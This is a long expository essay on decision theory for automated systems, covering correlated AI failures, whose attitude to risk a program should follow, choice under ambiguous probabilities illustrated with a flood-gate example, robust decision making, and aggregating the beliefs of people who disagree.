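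Separately written programs also fail on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated a classic 1986 experiment with AI coding agents in place of human programmers. The agents wrote programs in three languages from the same specification, for software that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The 48 programs that passed a first screening were then run on a million random inputs. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

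Taking a majority vote among programs still helped. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups had no failures. Voting among three copies of the same program would not reduce failures, assuming the copies respond identically to the same input.

Researchers disagree about how much of this counts as excess agreement. Studies cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that this excess can almost disappear if analysts change their assumptions about how independent models would answer. For example, models may agree on a wrong answer because the question is misleading. The dispute matters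 less to a grid or flood operator, because simultaneous failures do the same damage whatever their cause.

Users have little reason to worry about such patterns, since each sees only one copy. The high-level point of view can therefore favour more caution, or different programs at different sites, instead of risk neutrality. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) recounts that Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still reduce social welfare through correlated failures.

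### The case for users and the case for designers

Liberal neutrality is the most promising argument for letting users decide. If reasonable people disagree about how much risk to take, a company or government should not impose its own answer on them. Adjustable settings would leave the decision to individuals. Defenders of such settings usually apply this argument to moral views, but Thoma points out that it also applies to attitudes to risk.

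Another common argument is that a fixed setting would be paternalistic. In a talk on the same subject, Thoma replies that this begs the question, because overriding a choice is paternalistic only if the choice belonged to the user. This reply also weakens the appeal to liberal neutrality, because in both of Thoma's cases the people who may die are not the users, and it is unclear why a driver's taste for risk should determine how much danger a pedestrian faces.

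Users do have a claim based on responsibility. They decide to switch the program on, they may witness the harm, and they often have a duty to supervise. It would be unfair to blame them for a choice that makes sense only as part of a policy for thousands of cases. Clatterbuck and colleagues give the example of a 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors charged only the safety driver, although the car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact and Uber had disabled an automatic braking system that the driver believed was on.

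It also seems unfair to hold designers responsible for the total number of deaths if they give cars a cautious setting on drivers' behalf and that total rises. Luck partly determines which users end up in dangerous situations, which is a reason to hold all users together, or the manufacturer, responsible. But the strongest argument for the high-level view is that designers do make the choice for every copy. To act as each user would, they would have to disregard deaths that they can predict.

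Coordination is a weaker argument for central control than it seems. If people can set their own cars to protect passengers first, they may all do so and end up worse off than under a shared, less selfish rule. Users could agree to that rule for their own benefit. But in Thoma's two cases, no user's choice affects anyone else's outcomes or probabilities, so a cautious user gains nothing by being made to accept a risk-neutral program.

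Thoma finds neither answer comfortable. Under the low-level view, designers and regulators have to accept results that are almost certainly worse overall. The high-level view gives companies and governments control over choices that people used to make for themselves, and leaves users with programs that sometimes save nobody when they could have saved someone for certain. Some writers reply that designers, users and others share agency. Thoma answers that before these parties could negotiate a solution, they would have to agree whether they were deciding about one case or thousands, which is what they disagree about. In a blog post, Thoma allows that the right answer may depend on the context.

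A third point of view is that of the people in danger, and in these two cases it supports risk neutrality even if the choice is made only once. Four people's lives depend on where the rescue team goes. Someone equally likely to be any of them has a 25% chance of being saved if the team goes to the first accident and a 37.5% chance if it goes to the second. Even if the second rescue had only a 34% chance of success, going there would give that person a 25.5% chance. In the lane case, someone equally likely to be any of the three people has a 0.1% chance of dying if the car stays in lane and a 0.067% chance if it changes. Like a household at the dam, such a person should want the better chance of surviving, however cautious they are.

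This argument doesn't require the risks to be independent, so it also applies when one storm strikes every dam. Its weakness is that it assumes everyone has an equal chance of being in each position. People who are often at the site of the certain rescue could reasonably object to a policy that always sends the team elsewhere.

### Proxies and tools

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two models for AI agents. A proxy agent, such as an assistant that writes emails and arranges meetings in someone's name, represents its user and should copy the user's attitude to risk. An off-the-shelf tool is a means of getting a good result, and its developers set its attitude to risk or keep it within narrow limits.

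The tool model can still give users a choice. Investment firms offer savers a short menu of funds and publish how each would have performed. In one such table, a conservative portfolio would have turned $10,000 in 1970 into about $390,000 by 2014, with a maximum loss of 14%. An aggressive one would have reached about $892,000, with a maximum loss of 44%. None of the portfolios consists entirely of stocks. Savers can use the table to see what caution costs them. Developers could publish similar records for AI agents. A travel assistant's record might show how many flights its users missed and how long they waited at airports.

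Developers have many options between full deference to the user and full control. They can copy the user's attitude to risk but exclude reckless ones, start from a default that adapts to the user, or base it on people with similar characteristics. They can also offer a menu of fixed attitudes, or vary the attitude with the stakes and the subject. Under full control, the system applies a single attitude for all users and all tasks.

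Developers also have duties to people who never chose the program. Copying a user's caution does not protect these people, because caution about one thing can mean recklessness about another. For example, a car that copies its user's strong aversion to being late could speed. A program that distributes electricity affects millions of people. Agents that are better than people at securing apartments or concert tickets put everyone who lacks such an agent at a disadvantage. Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that developers should test how their agents behave under different attitudes to risk and refuse to copy the most dangerous attitudes.

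The proxy model suits a personal assistant much better than a flood barrier, because the households behind a barrier have to share one decision. The barrier's operator has to choose one attitude to risk for all of them, as the developer of a tool does, but dissatisfied households can't pick another. The operator therefore has more reason than an investment firm to publish the chosen level of caution and its likely drawbacks.

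### Rules for taking risks on someone's behalf

Even a program with a single principal needs a rule for whose attitude to follow. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma uses a medical example. One treatment costs the patient two years of life for certain, and another has a 10% chance of costing 18 years and otherwise costs nothing. The second loses only 1.8 years on average, but a patient could reasonably choose either. If someone else has to decide, they could follow one of three rules:

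- Deferential: use the patient's own attitude to risk, or the best available estimate of it.
- Required: use a particular attitude whatever the patient's is, such as risk neutrality or the most cautious reasonable attitude.
- Permissive: use any reasonable attitude, including the decision-maker's own.

Health economists often follow a required rule without calling it one. They measure how good different states of health are, usually without involving risk, and then maximize the expected total. This approach is risk neutral about health even if every patient would prefer caution.

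The case for deference depends on what an attitude to risk is. Suppose a doctor chooses the second treatment for a patient who would have chosen the first, and the patient is lucky and loses no years. If caution is only a method for getting what one values, the patient has lost nothing. But if the patient also values not being exposed to a large loss, the doctor has taken something from them even though they lost no years. Thoma finds the case for deference strong if people value avoiding the exposure itself, and doubtful if caution is only a method. An attitude to risk might be like a habit of picking the left-hand of two identical lettuces, which nobody else needs to respect. Or it might be part of a person's character, in which case respect for their autonomy could require deference.

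Luc Bovens defends some freedom for the decision-maker, because they may reasonably refuse to let a terrible outcome happen while they are responsible. Thoma notes that the same reasoning could excuse taking more risk than the patient would, if the decision-maker could not bear to deny the patient a chance of something much better.

When the patient's attitude to risk is unknown, Buchak recommends the most cautious reasonable one. Clatterbuck and colleagues report the example of a carpool driver who finds that the rear seat belts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to set off anyway, but not to repair the belts and arrive late, even if everyone would have preferred to leave on time. The example is persuasive because a delay is trivial compared with an injury. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that missing a large gain can be as bad as suffering a loss, so a client whose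 adviser invests too cautiously has a real complaint. Assuming that losses always matter more than missed gains already favors caution.

The question is harder when it concerns the worst off. Lisa Hecht argues that a risky choice for someone else can be justified if it gives them a chance of reaching a minimally decent life. Julian Jonker argues nearly the opposite, that people's vulnerability is an especially strong reason to be cautious on their behalf. Both could be right about different cases, since a gamble is easier to justify for someone who has little to lose than for someone who has more to lose.

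People do not consistently follow any of the stricter rules. In a meta-analysis, Evan Polman and Kaiyang Wu found that what people decide for others has little to do with what they predict those others would decide. People are sometimes more cautious when deciding for others than for themselves, and sometimes less.

Language models vary as well. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on choices between a sure number of tokens and a 50/50 gamble worth 10 tokens on average. The models chose for themselves, for another AI and for a person, and had to estimate what the other AI or the person would prefer. Five models chose differently depending on the recipient, and all five were at least as cautious for a person as for themselves or another AI. Kimi K3, for example, valued the gamble at about 9.6 tokens for itself and 7.8 for a person. The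 other four, including GPT-5.6, made no clear distinction between recipients and stayed close to risk neutrality. The tokens had no value in this part of the experiment, so the results show what the models assume about people more than how they would act with a person's savings.

Deferring to people's own attitudes to risk is harder when a program acts for a group, because of the conflict Nebel found between unanimous preferences and dominance. Ittay Nissan-Rozen and Jonathan Fiat argue that planners can avoid such conflicts only by applying one attitude to risk, either neutral or averse, to everyone. A personal assistant can reasonably defer to its user, but a program that runs a flood barrier may have to use one attitude for everyone, even if its operator knows exactly how cautious each household is.

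## Choosing when the probabilities are not known

Even after deciding how cautious a flood program should be, an operator needs probabilities to apply that caution. Suppose the engineers say only that the chance of a breach is between 0.5% and 2%. Keeping the gates shut would then lose 5 to 20 homes on average, while opening them would lose 15, so comparing expected losses does not show which option is better.

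### Ellsberg's urn

The obvious response is to pick one number from the range and carry on. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg published a thought experiment that casts doubt on this, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) sets out. An urn holds 90 marbles. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. People choose between bets I and II and then between bets III and IV, all for the same prize:

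| Bet | Wins if the marble is | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| I | red | 1/3 |
| II | blue | between 0 and 2/3 |
| III | red or yellow | between 1/3 and 1 |
| IV | blue or yellow | 2/3 |

Many people choose I and IV, the bets with a known chance of winning. No single probability distribution fits both choices. Someone who maximizes expected utility and picks I over II must think red more likely than blue. Picking IV over III implies the reverse, since yellow wins either way.

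Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard these choices as a mistake in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). In ordinary life, whoever offers a bet may be able to rig it, so people learn to distrust unknown odds, and they carry the habit into experiments where nobody can tamper with the urn. Some experiments suggest that these choices are less common than researchers usually assume.

The case for representing ambiguity can also be made without relying on how people bet, because a single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. A coin that has landed heads in about half of 100 tosses and a coin that nobody has ever tossed would both get a probability of 50%, although there is far more evidence about the first. In the same way, "1%" could summarize a century of records from similar dams or one engineer's guess. Defenders of single probabilities answer that the difference shows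 up later, because new evidence will move the guess much further than the well-supported estimate. That is true, but under their approach the difference in evidence doesn't affect a choice the program has to make now, and the dispute is about whether it should.

### What the program can store

A program can represent ambiguity in at least four ways:

- A set of probability distributions, containing every distribution that the evidence allows. For the urn, there would be one for each possible number of blue marbles from 0 to 60.
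- An interval for each event, such as 0.5% to 2% for a breach.
- A weighting over several models, where each model supplies its own probabilities and the weights express how far the planner trusts each model.
- A list of scenarios with no probabilities at all.

A set holds more information than intervals do. Blue and yellow each have a chance between 0 and 2/3, but the two intervals don't record that these chances always add up to 2/3. A program that stored only these two intervals, and not the share of red marbles, could not work out that bet IV has a known chance of winning.

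Intervals can appear even when engineers know the probability of each event exactly. Suppose two dams each have a 1% chance of failing, and nobody knows whether the same storm would threaten both. If p and q are the two chances, the chance that both dams fail obeys

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(both fail) ≤ min(p, q)

so it lies anywhere between 0 and 1%. An engineer who assumed independence would put it at 0.01%, a precise figure with no evidence behind it.

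### The rules and their answers

In the formulas below, Eₚ(a) is the expected utility of option a under the distribution p, and p can be any distribution that the evidence allows. For the gates, utility is minus the number of homes lost.

Worst-case expected utility chooses the option a with the highest value of

min over p of Eₚ(a)

Holding could lose 20 homes in expectation and opening loses 15, so the program opens the gates. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived this rule from axioms in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). They weaken the independence axiom so that it covers only mixtures with a prospect whose value doesn't depend on the unknown state. They also add an axiom of uncertainty aversion, by which a mixture of two equally good prospects is at least as good as either. For example, a person might be indifferent between betting on blue and betting on yellow but prefer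 to let a fair coin choose the colour, because that gives exactly a 1/3 chance of winning, whatever is in the urn. They prove that a decision-maker who satisfies these axioms and some standard conditions ranks prospects by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions.

Minimax regret chooses the option with the lowest value of

max over p of [max over b of Eₚ(b) − Eₚ(a)]

The expression in square brackets is the regret, which is how much worse option a does than the best option b under the same distribution. If the chance of a breach is 2%, holding has an expected loss of 5 more homes than opening. If it is 0.5%, opening has an expected loss of 10 more than holding. The greatest regret is 5 for holding and 10 for opening, so the program holds. Leonard Savage's original 1951 version used no probabilities and compared what happens in each state of the world. If the dam breaks,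 holding has a regret of 985 homes, and if it withstands the water, opening has a regret of 15. Under that version the program opens the gates, so a designer who specifies "minimax regret" must also say whether the program should compare options across distributions or across states of the world.

The smooth model, from Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, gives each distribution p a weight μ(p) and chooses the option with the highest value of

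μ(p₁)φ(Eₚ₁(a)) + μ(p₂)φ(Eₚ₂(a)) + …

The function φ describes the attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility. If it rises more and more slowly, the decision-maker dislikes not knowing which distribution is right, much as a curved utility function expresses a dislike of known risks. One version is φ(x) = −e^(−αx)/α, where a larger α means more aversion. Suppose the planner gives equal weight to a model with a 0.5% chance of a breach and one with a 2% chance. Holding is then as bad as a known expected loss of

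(1/α) × ln(½e^(5α) + ½e^(20α)) homes

This is about 13.9 for α = 0.05 and 16.8 for α = 0.2, and the program starts opening the gates at an α of about 0.096. As α grows without limit, the figure approaches 20, which the worst-case rule uses.

Permissive rules don't try to name a winner. The best known, E-admissibility, keeps an option a if there is at least one distribution p in the set for which

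Eₚ(a) ≥ Eₚ(b) for every other option b

Holding is best if the chance is below 1.5% and opening is best if it is above, so the rule keeps both.

| Rule | Figure for holding | Figure for opening | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case expected loss | 20 | 15 | Open |
| Greatest regret | 5 | 10 | Hold |
| Expected loss at the midpoint, 1.25% | 12.5 | 15 | Hold |
| Smooth model, α = 0.05 | 13.9 | 15 | Hold |
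| Smooth model, α = 0.2 | 16.8 | 15 | Open |
| Permissive | 5 to 20 | 15 | Either |

If the set contains a single distribution, all these rules reduce to expected utility. So the rules in the table differ only in how they handle ambiguity.

### Where the worst case comes from

The worst-case rule depends on which probabilities people include in the set. If the engineers' range had stopped at 1.4%, the worst case for holding would have been 14 homes and the program would have held. The lower end of the range has no influence, since the program would still open the gates if the range ran from one in a million to 2%. An engineer who knows this can determine the decision by adding or removing one pessimistic model.

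Klibanoff and colleagues object that the set of distributions mixes evidence with caution. A wide set may mean that the evidence is poor or that the designer is cautious, and nobody can tell which from the program's choices. If the designer says the set reflects only the evidence, the program's caution is fixed at its most extreme, because only the worst distribution counts. The smooth model separates the two by representing beliefs with μ and caution with φ. It suits cases where a planner has several experts or climate models and some idea of how credible each is. These credibility weights are hard to find, because an engineer who can't say how likely a breach is may be no better at saying how likely each flood model is to be right.

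The worst-case rule can also choose an option that no distribution supports. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, considers bets on a coin whose chance of heads is between 28% and 70%. Three of them are enough to show the problem:

| Bet | Heads | Tails | Lowest expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | 0 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Mixed | 3 | 2 | 2.28 |
| Sure | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 |

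The worst-case rule picks the sure bet, even though for every chance of heads at least one of the other two bets has a higher expected gain. Choosing the tails bet with a probability of 20% and the mixed bet with 80% would give an expected gain of 2.4 whichever way the coin lands. A program that applies the worst-case rule would find this combination if it were allowed to randomize. If it had to pick one bet from a fixed list, it would choose the sure bet and gain less. Applying E-admissibility first would have removed the sure bet, because no chance of heads makes it the best option.

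Maximality, a more permissive rule, removes an option only if a single other option is better under every distribution. It keeps the sure bet, because neither rival is better throughout the range. When there are only two options, as in the dam case, the two permissive rules always give the same result. *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues, examines what a planner loses by comparing options only two at a time.

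### Regret and the list of options

A different weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the decision. Suppose the two ends of the engineers' range correspond to a lower and a higher flood peak, and the program could also divert the water into an old channel. At the higher peak, the water would drain away safely, but at the lower peak, the weaker flow would leave silt that makes the channel overflow.

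| Option | Expected loss, lower peak | Expected loss, higher peak | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | 5 | 20 | 12 |
| Open | 15 | 15 | 10 |
| Divert | 18 | 8 | 13 |

Adding the channel changes the option with the lowest regret from holding to opening, even though the program doesn't use the channel and nobody has learned anything new about the dam. The change isn't entirely arbitrary, because the channel shows how much better the program could have done in a high flood. But an operator who wants the gates open can propose a channel to get that result, so the list of options needs to be fixed in advance, as it does when a program scales everyone from 0 to 1.

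### Paying not to know

Ambiguity can also make a program avoid information. In *Can free evidence be bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) describe two urns that each hold ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the number of each colour in each urn is unknown. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. A bet on black wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

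Before anyone looks at the coin, the chance of black is exactly ½, since any surplus of black marbles in one urn means a shortage in the other. The bet's expected value is therefore ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1. Suppose the decision-maker can then find out for free which urn the coin selected. Whichever urn it is, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because nobody knows what either urn contains. The bet's worst expected value drops to −1, so someone who follows the worst-case rule will refuse it and get 0. If they foresee this, they will pay up to 1 not to learn which urn it was.

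Philosophers call this widening of a probability "dilation". The smooth model can have the same effect. If the decision-maker gives equal weight to all the black marbles being in X and all of them being in Y, an α above about 0.6 makes them refuse the bet after learning the urn. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this cannot happen with a single distribution. Someone who learns first can choose the best option for each possible finding, and the average of those best results is never lower than the best average available without learning.

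The permissive rules do somewhat better. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality sometimes allows a decision-maker to pay to avoid free evidence but never requires this. That only partly solves the problem for a program, because its designer still has to make sure it doesn't pay when the rule allows it to.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein add a problem with sunk costs. Suppose someone will learn whether the marble drawn from Ellsberg's urn is yellow and, if it isn't, will then bet on red or blue. Beforehand, they can also buy a ticket that pays the prize if the marble is yellow. Under the worst-case rule, the best plan without the ticket is to bet on red, as in bet I, and the best plan with it is to bet on blue, as in bet IV. If the marble turns out not to be yellow, the ticket is worthless, and the evidence about red and blue is the same whether or not they bought it. Yet someone who keeps to the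 plan will bet on blue if they bought the ticket and on red if they didn't. Someone who abandons the plan and decides afresh can end up with less than another plan would have given, whichever marble is drawn.

Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such results are trade-offs that naturally come with ambiguity, not signs that the theories are unreasonable. This reply has some merit, because each result comes from a conflict between a good plan and a good later choice. If the person betting on the two urns could commit in advance to accepting the bet whatever they learned, learning would not leave them worse off. Software can make such commitments, but it must then sometimes act against its own rule, as with risk-weighted expected utility.

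### Where permissive rules stop

Unlike the worst-case rule, permissive rules can exclude more options as evidence accumulates. Troffaes notes that a smaller set of distributions never leaves more options to choose from. If further tests narrowed the engineers' range to between 0.5% and 1.4%, both permissive rules would exclude opening the gates.

Permissive rules can be too lenient over a series of choices. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets, offered one after the other, on a single toss of a coin of unknown bias. The first loses 10 on heads and wins 15 on tails, and the second wins 15 on heads and loses 10 on tails. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5. But the expected value of each bet alone could be anything from −10 to 15, so a permissive rule allows someone to refuse each in turn and gain nothing. A program that evaluated the bets together would identify the sure gain and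 could rule out refusing both.

A set that is too wide also makes learning impossible. Suppose a program starts with every probability from 0 to 1 that a certain type of gate is faulty. After each inspection, it updates every probability in the set by Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Probabilities that started near 0 or 1 need overwhelming evidence to move, so even after a thousand inspections with ordinary findings, the set still stretches from 0 to 1. The designer therefore has to exclude the extremes at the start, which requires some judgement about probabilities.

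When a permissive rule leaves several options, a person or a second rule has to choose among them. In Ningbo, software only advises the operators who decide on reservoir releases, so a list of defensible options could be useful. A storm barrier that closes without waiting for a person needs a second rule. The philosopher Seamus Bradley defends sets of probabilities in a doctoral thesis, but he reaches largely negative conclusions when he applies permissive rules to climate decisions.

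### The Bayesian reply

A Bayesian would avoid these problems by giving the program one probability distribution. The program would then never pay to avoid free evidence, its choices would not depend on sunk costs, and adding an option that it didn't choose would never change its ranking of the others. The Bayesian would treat the engineers' range only as a reason to collect more data. On this view, accepting ambiguity aversion means giving up several sound principles to accommodate some odd bets on an urn.

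The weak point is the choice of distribution. Even the midpoint of a range, which looks neutral, depends on how the engineers express the range. In the earlier flood example, the midpoint of 0.5% to 3% a year is 1.75%, so holding loses 17.5 homes in expectation and the program opens the gates. Hydrologists often express the same information as a return period, the average number of years between events. The range is then 200 to about 33 years, and its midpoint is about 117 years, or 0.86% a year, so holding loses only 8.6 homes in expectation and the program keeps the gates shut. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a case from climate science, where a model can describe the same process by how long ice stays in clouds or by how fast it falls. One quantity is the inverse of the other, so spreading probability evenly over the first spreads it unevenly over the second.

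Some Bayesians accept this and say that people may adopt any distribution consistent with the evidence. That may be acceptable for someone betting their own money, but it is harder to accept from an operator whose unexplained choice of midpoint decides whether 15 households lose their homes, especially when different people would choose different distributions. But an operator who uses any of the other rules also has to make a choice that the evidence doesn't force, whether of the set, the weights, α or the list of options. The Bayesian at least has only one such choice to defend, and can show how much depends on it by publishing the probability at which the decision would change.

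### Robust decision making

Public planners have turned that last idea into a method. Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed for long-term policy, starts from the plans and asks in which futures they would fail. It usually runs as follows:

1. Planners and the people affected agree on the goals, the available measures, the uncertain factors and a computer model that connects them.
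2. Analysts simulate a proposed plan in hundreds or thousands of futures, each with a different combination of the uncertain factors.
3. An algorithm searches the results for simple conditions that separate the futures in which the plan fails from the rest.
4. Planners revise the plan to cope with those conditions, often by adding measures that take effect only if a warning sign appears.
5. They compare the plans' costs and failures, and repeat the process if none is good enough.

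Planners use probabilities only at the end, if at all, to ask whether the conditions for failure are likely enough to justify guarding against them. At the dam, the analysis would show that holding is the worse choice if the chance of a breach exceeds 1.5%. The engineers would then only need to judge whether the chance is above or below that figure, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

The US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages large dams in the American West, used the method in its 2012 study of the Colorado River. Nearly 40 million people depend on the river. The study combined many sequences of river flow, drawn from measurements, tree rings and climate models, with six scenarios for demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. This produced more than 20,000 simulated futures. One of the goals was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, above 1,000 feet.

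RAND's analysts found that the lake was in danger when the river's long-term average flow was below 15 million acre-feet a year (about 18.5 cubic kilometres) and there was also an eight-year drought with an average below 13 million. The first figure is close to the average of the past century, so the lake could be in danger even without an extreme climate scenario. The planners then grouped more than 150 proposals, including conservation, reuse of waste water and desalination, into four packages. The simulations introduced each package's measures as they became necessary, and the packages made failures rarer but did not eliminate them.

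The method makes disagreement easier to handle, because people who can't agree on how likely a drought is may still agree on its effects. The problem of where to draw the set's edge remains, because analysts choose which futures to simulate and what counts as failure. A threshold of 1,000 feet, for example, treats a lake at 999 feet like an empty one. The share of simulated futures in which a plan succeeds is also not its probability of success. Ranking plans by that share treats every simulated future as equally likely, so simulating more droughts could change the ranking.

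Operators in a city like Ningbo have no time for a workshop before each release of water. The software's designers could still run this analysis in advance, testing the program in thousands of simulated storms to find the conditions in which its advice fails. Operators could then watch for those conditions and take over when they appear.

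## When the people served disagree about the facts

Simulations can show a town how likely a breach must be to change its decision, but residents may still disagree about how likely a breach is. Suppose again that households upstream of the dam put the chance at 0.2% and households downstream put it at 5%. The decision changes at 1.5%, so the two groups want different decisions even if both care only about the total number of homes lost. Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes shared probabilities.

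### Why Harsanyi's result breaks down

The obvious extension is to let each person maximize expected utility with their own probabilities, as in Savage's theory. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, restates a theorem from 1995 that rules this out. It has four premises:

- Each person satisfies Savage's axioms.
- Society satisfies the same axioms.
- If everyone prefers one uncertain prospect to another, so does society.
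- People differ enough in both beliefs and tastes. For two people, this means roughly that they give some event different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

Society must then adopt one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under Harsanyi's stronger Pareto principle, which also covers cases where some people are indifferent, no social ranking satisfies all the premises.

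To see why, take one upstream and one downstream household. Respecting their unanimous preferences forces society to add up their expected utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but each household now calculates with its own probabilities. With equal weights, social welfare is

W = 0.002 u₁(breach) + 0.998 u₁(no breach) + 0.05 u₂(breach) + 0.95 u₂(no breach)

where u₁ is the upstream household's utility and u₂ the downstream household's. If the dam breaks, the downstream household's utility counts 25 times as much as the upstream household's. If the dam withstands the water, it counts slightly less. But a planner who satisfies Savage's axioms values outcomes in the same way whatever happens, so the ratio between the two weights has to be the same in both cases. That is possible only if the households agree on the probability or one of them has a weight of zero.

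*Social decision under uncertainty and responsibility for beliefs* (Hayashi and Lombardi, 2016) makes the same point with a weather example. When Amy expects sun and Bob expects rain, the Pareto principle requires society to give Amy more if the sun shines and Bob more if it rains.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

One of the premises has to go. According to Mongin, most writers would rather give up the Pareto principle than let society violate Savage's axioms. The best-known reason for doubting the principle comes from Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*. Two gentlemen have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, and either can still back out. For each of them, winning has a utility of 1, calling off the duel 0 and dying −5. Each is 85% sure that he will win, so each expects

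0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.1

and prefers to fight. By the Pareto principle, society should prefer the duel too. But the two estimates add up to 170%, so at least one of them is much too high, and the two men's utilities will add up to −4 whoever wins.

The duellists agree to fight because their disagreements about who will win and who should win cancel out. Mongin calls such agreement spurious unanimity. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve the duel, not that society should forbid it.

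People can also agree on a voting rule because they hold conflicting beliefs. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both want to require a two-thirds majority, because each side believes that more than two-thirds of voters share its view.

Mongin argues that a planner needs reasons for a ranking, and that these are the beliefs and utilities behind a shared preference, not the preference itself. If people's beliefs and utilities conflict, the planner has no shared reasons to adopt. Such cases are common. In Savage's framework, two people will agree about some prospects for opposite reasons whenever their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders.

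Mongin also applies the argument to choices without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that a new bridge will end a poor country's traditional way of life and make its people's lives more convenient. One group welcomes the first effect and regrets the second, the other feels the reverse, and both favor the bridge on balance. Mongin holds that this agreement doesn't oblige the planner to build it either. That goes too far, because buyers and sellers also agree for opposite reasons, and both usually gain. Unlike the duellists, one of whom will not get what he expects, both groups will get what they expect from the bridge.

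### Which agreements should count

Gilboa and colleagues respond by restricting the Pareto principle. Society has to respect a unanimous judgement only if everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the events that matter to the choice. This removes the duel, and it makes the rest of Harsanyi's programme possible again. Society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probability for any event is a weighted sum of individual probabilities:

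p₀ = b₁p₁ + b₂p₂ + … + bₙpₙ, where the weights b add up to 1

The second result is surprising, because the restricted principle doesn't mention conflicting beliefs. The proof starts from events to which everyone gives a probability of ½. Everyone is indifferent between betting on or against such an event, so society must be indifferent too and also give it a probability of ½. If there are enough events, this is possible only if society's probabilities are weighted sums of people's own. As Hayashi and Lombardi point out, the argument is much weaker when there are only a few possible states, because people may then agree on the probability of almost no events.

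With equal weights, society gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and an expected utility of −2, so it prefers no duel. At the dam, the estimates of 0.2% and 5% average 2.6%. Keeping the gates shut would then lose 26 homes in expectation, so the program opens them. It would keep them shut if the downstream estimate had a weight below about 27%, and the theorem doesn't determine the weight. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives axioms that do. They require society to average people's beliefs and to add up their utilities after scaling everyone's to the same range.

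Even with equal weights, the result depends on the kind of average. A geometric average takes the square root of the product of the two estimates of the chance of a breach, does the same for the chance of no breach, and rescales the results to add up to 1. It puts the chance of a breach at about 1%, so the program keeps the gates shut. One advantage of the geometric average over the ordinary one is that it gives the same answer whether people take new evidence into account before or after averaging.

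Any average can go wrong when people know different things. *Social Preference Under Twofold Uncertainty* (Mongin and Pivato, 2019) describes a card drawn from a pack with a single joker. One person privately learns that the card is not black, and another that it is not red. Together, these facts show that it is the joker. But each person alone gives the joker a probability of about 4%, so both would rather bet on an ordinary card. Because they agree on this probability, even the restricted Pareto principle implies that society should do the same.

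Mongin and Pivato call this complementary ignorance. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) adds that a planner who knows enough about people's beliefs to apply the restricted principle already knows enough to combine their private information. An operator should therefore ask the upstream and downstream engineers for their data before averaging their conclusions.

Mongin and Pivato propose separating two sources of uncertainty: an objective one, whose probabilities people agree on, and a subjective one, whose probabilities they may disagree on. Everyone near the dam might accept the manufacturer's figures on how often a gate motor fails but disagree about how high the water will rise. Under one of their theorems, society respects unanimous preferences about the motors for any given water level, but not unanimous preferences that depend on people's forecasts of the water level. It adds up utilities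 with fixed weights and forms its own probabilities for the water level, which need not be related to the residents' estimates. This avoids both the duel and the problem with the cards, but the operator has to get those probabilities from another source, such as a flood model.

Other proposals keep the Pareto principle for cases of disagreement but add a test. The No-Betting Pareto condition, which Mongin and Pivato review, requires at least one probability under which the choice would be better for everyone. The duel fails because each man needs a chance of winning above five-sixths, and no single probability gives both men that chance. Hayashi and Lombardi use a stricter test, in which each person must gain according to everyone's beliefs. The duel fails this test too, because each duellist has an expected utility of −4.1 by his opponent's estimate.

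### Ranges of probabilities

People can agree more easily when each has a range of probabilities in mind instead of a single estimate. In 2016 Danan, Gajdos, Hill and Tallon studied people who each have a set of probability distributions and judge one option at least as good as another only if it is so under every distribution in their set. Society can then respect all unanimous judgements and still give everyone some weight, provided at least one distribution is in everyone's set. Society's own set must contain only distributions that everyone shares.

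Suppose upstream households put the chance of a breach at 0.1% to 1%, and downstream households put it at 0.5% to 5%. Society may then use only the range both groups accept, 0.5% to 1%. A program that adds up the households' losses would keep the gates shut, because that loses 5 to 10 homes in expectation, while opening them loses 15. By the downstream estimates, keeping them shut could lose 5 to 50. The rule thus discards the probabilities above 1%, which worry downstream households most.

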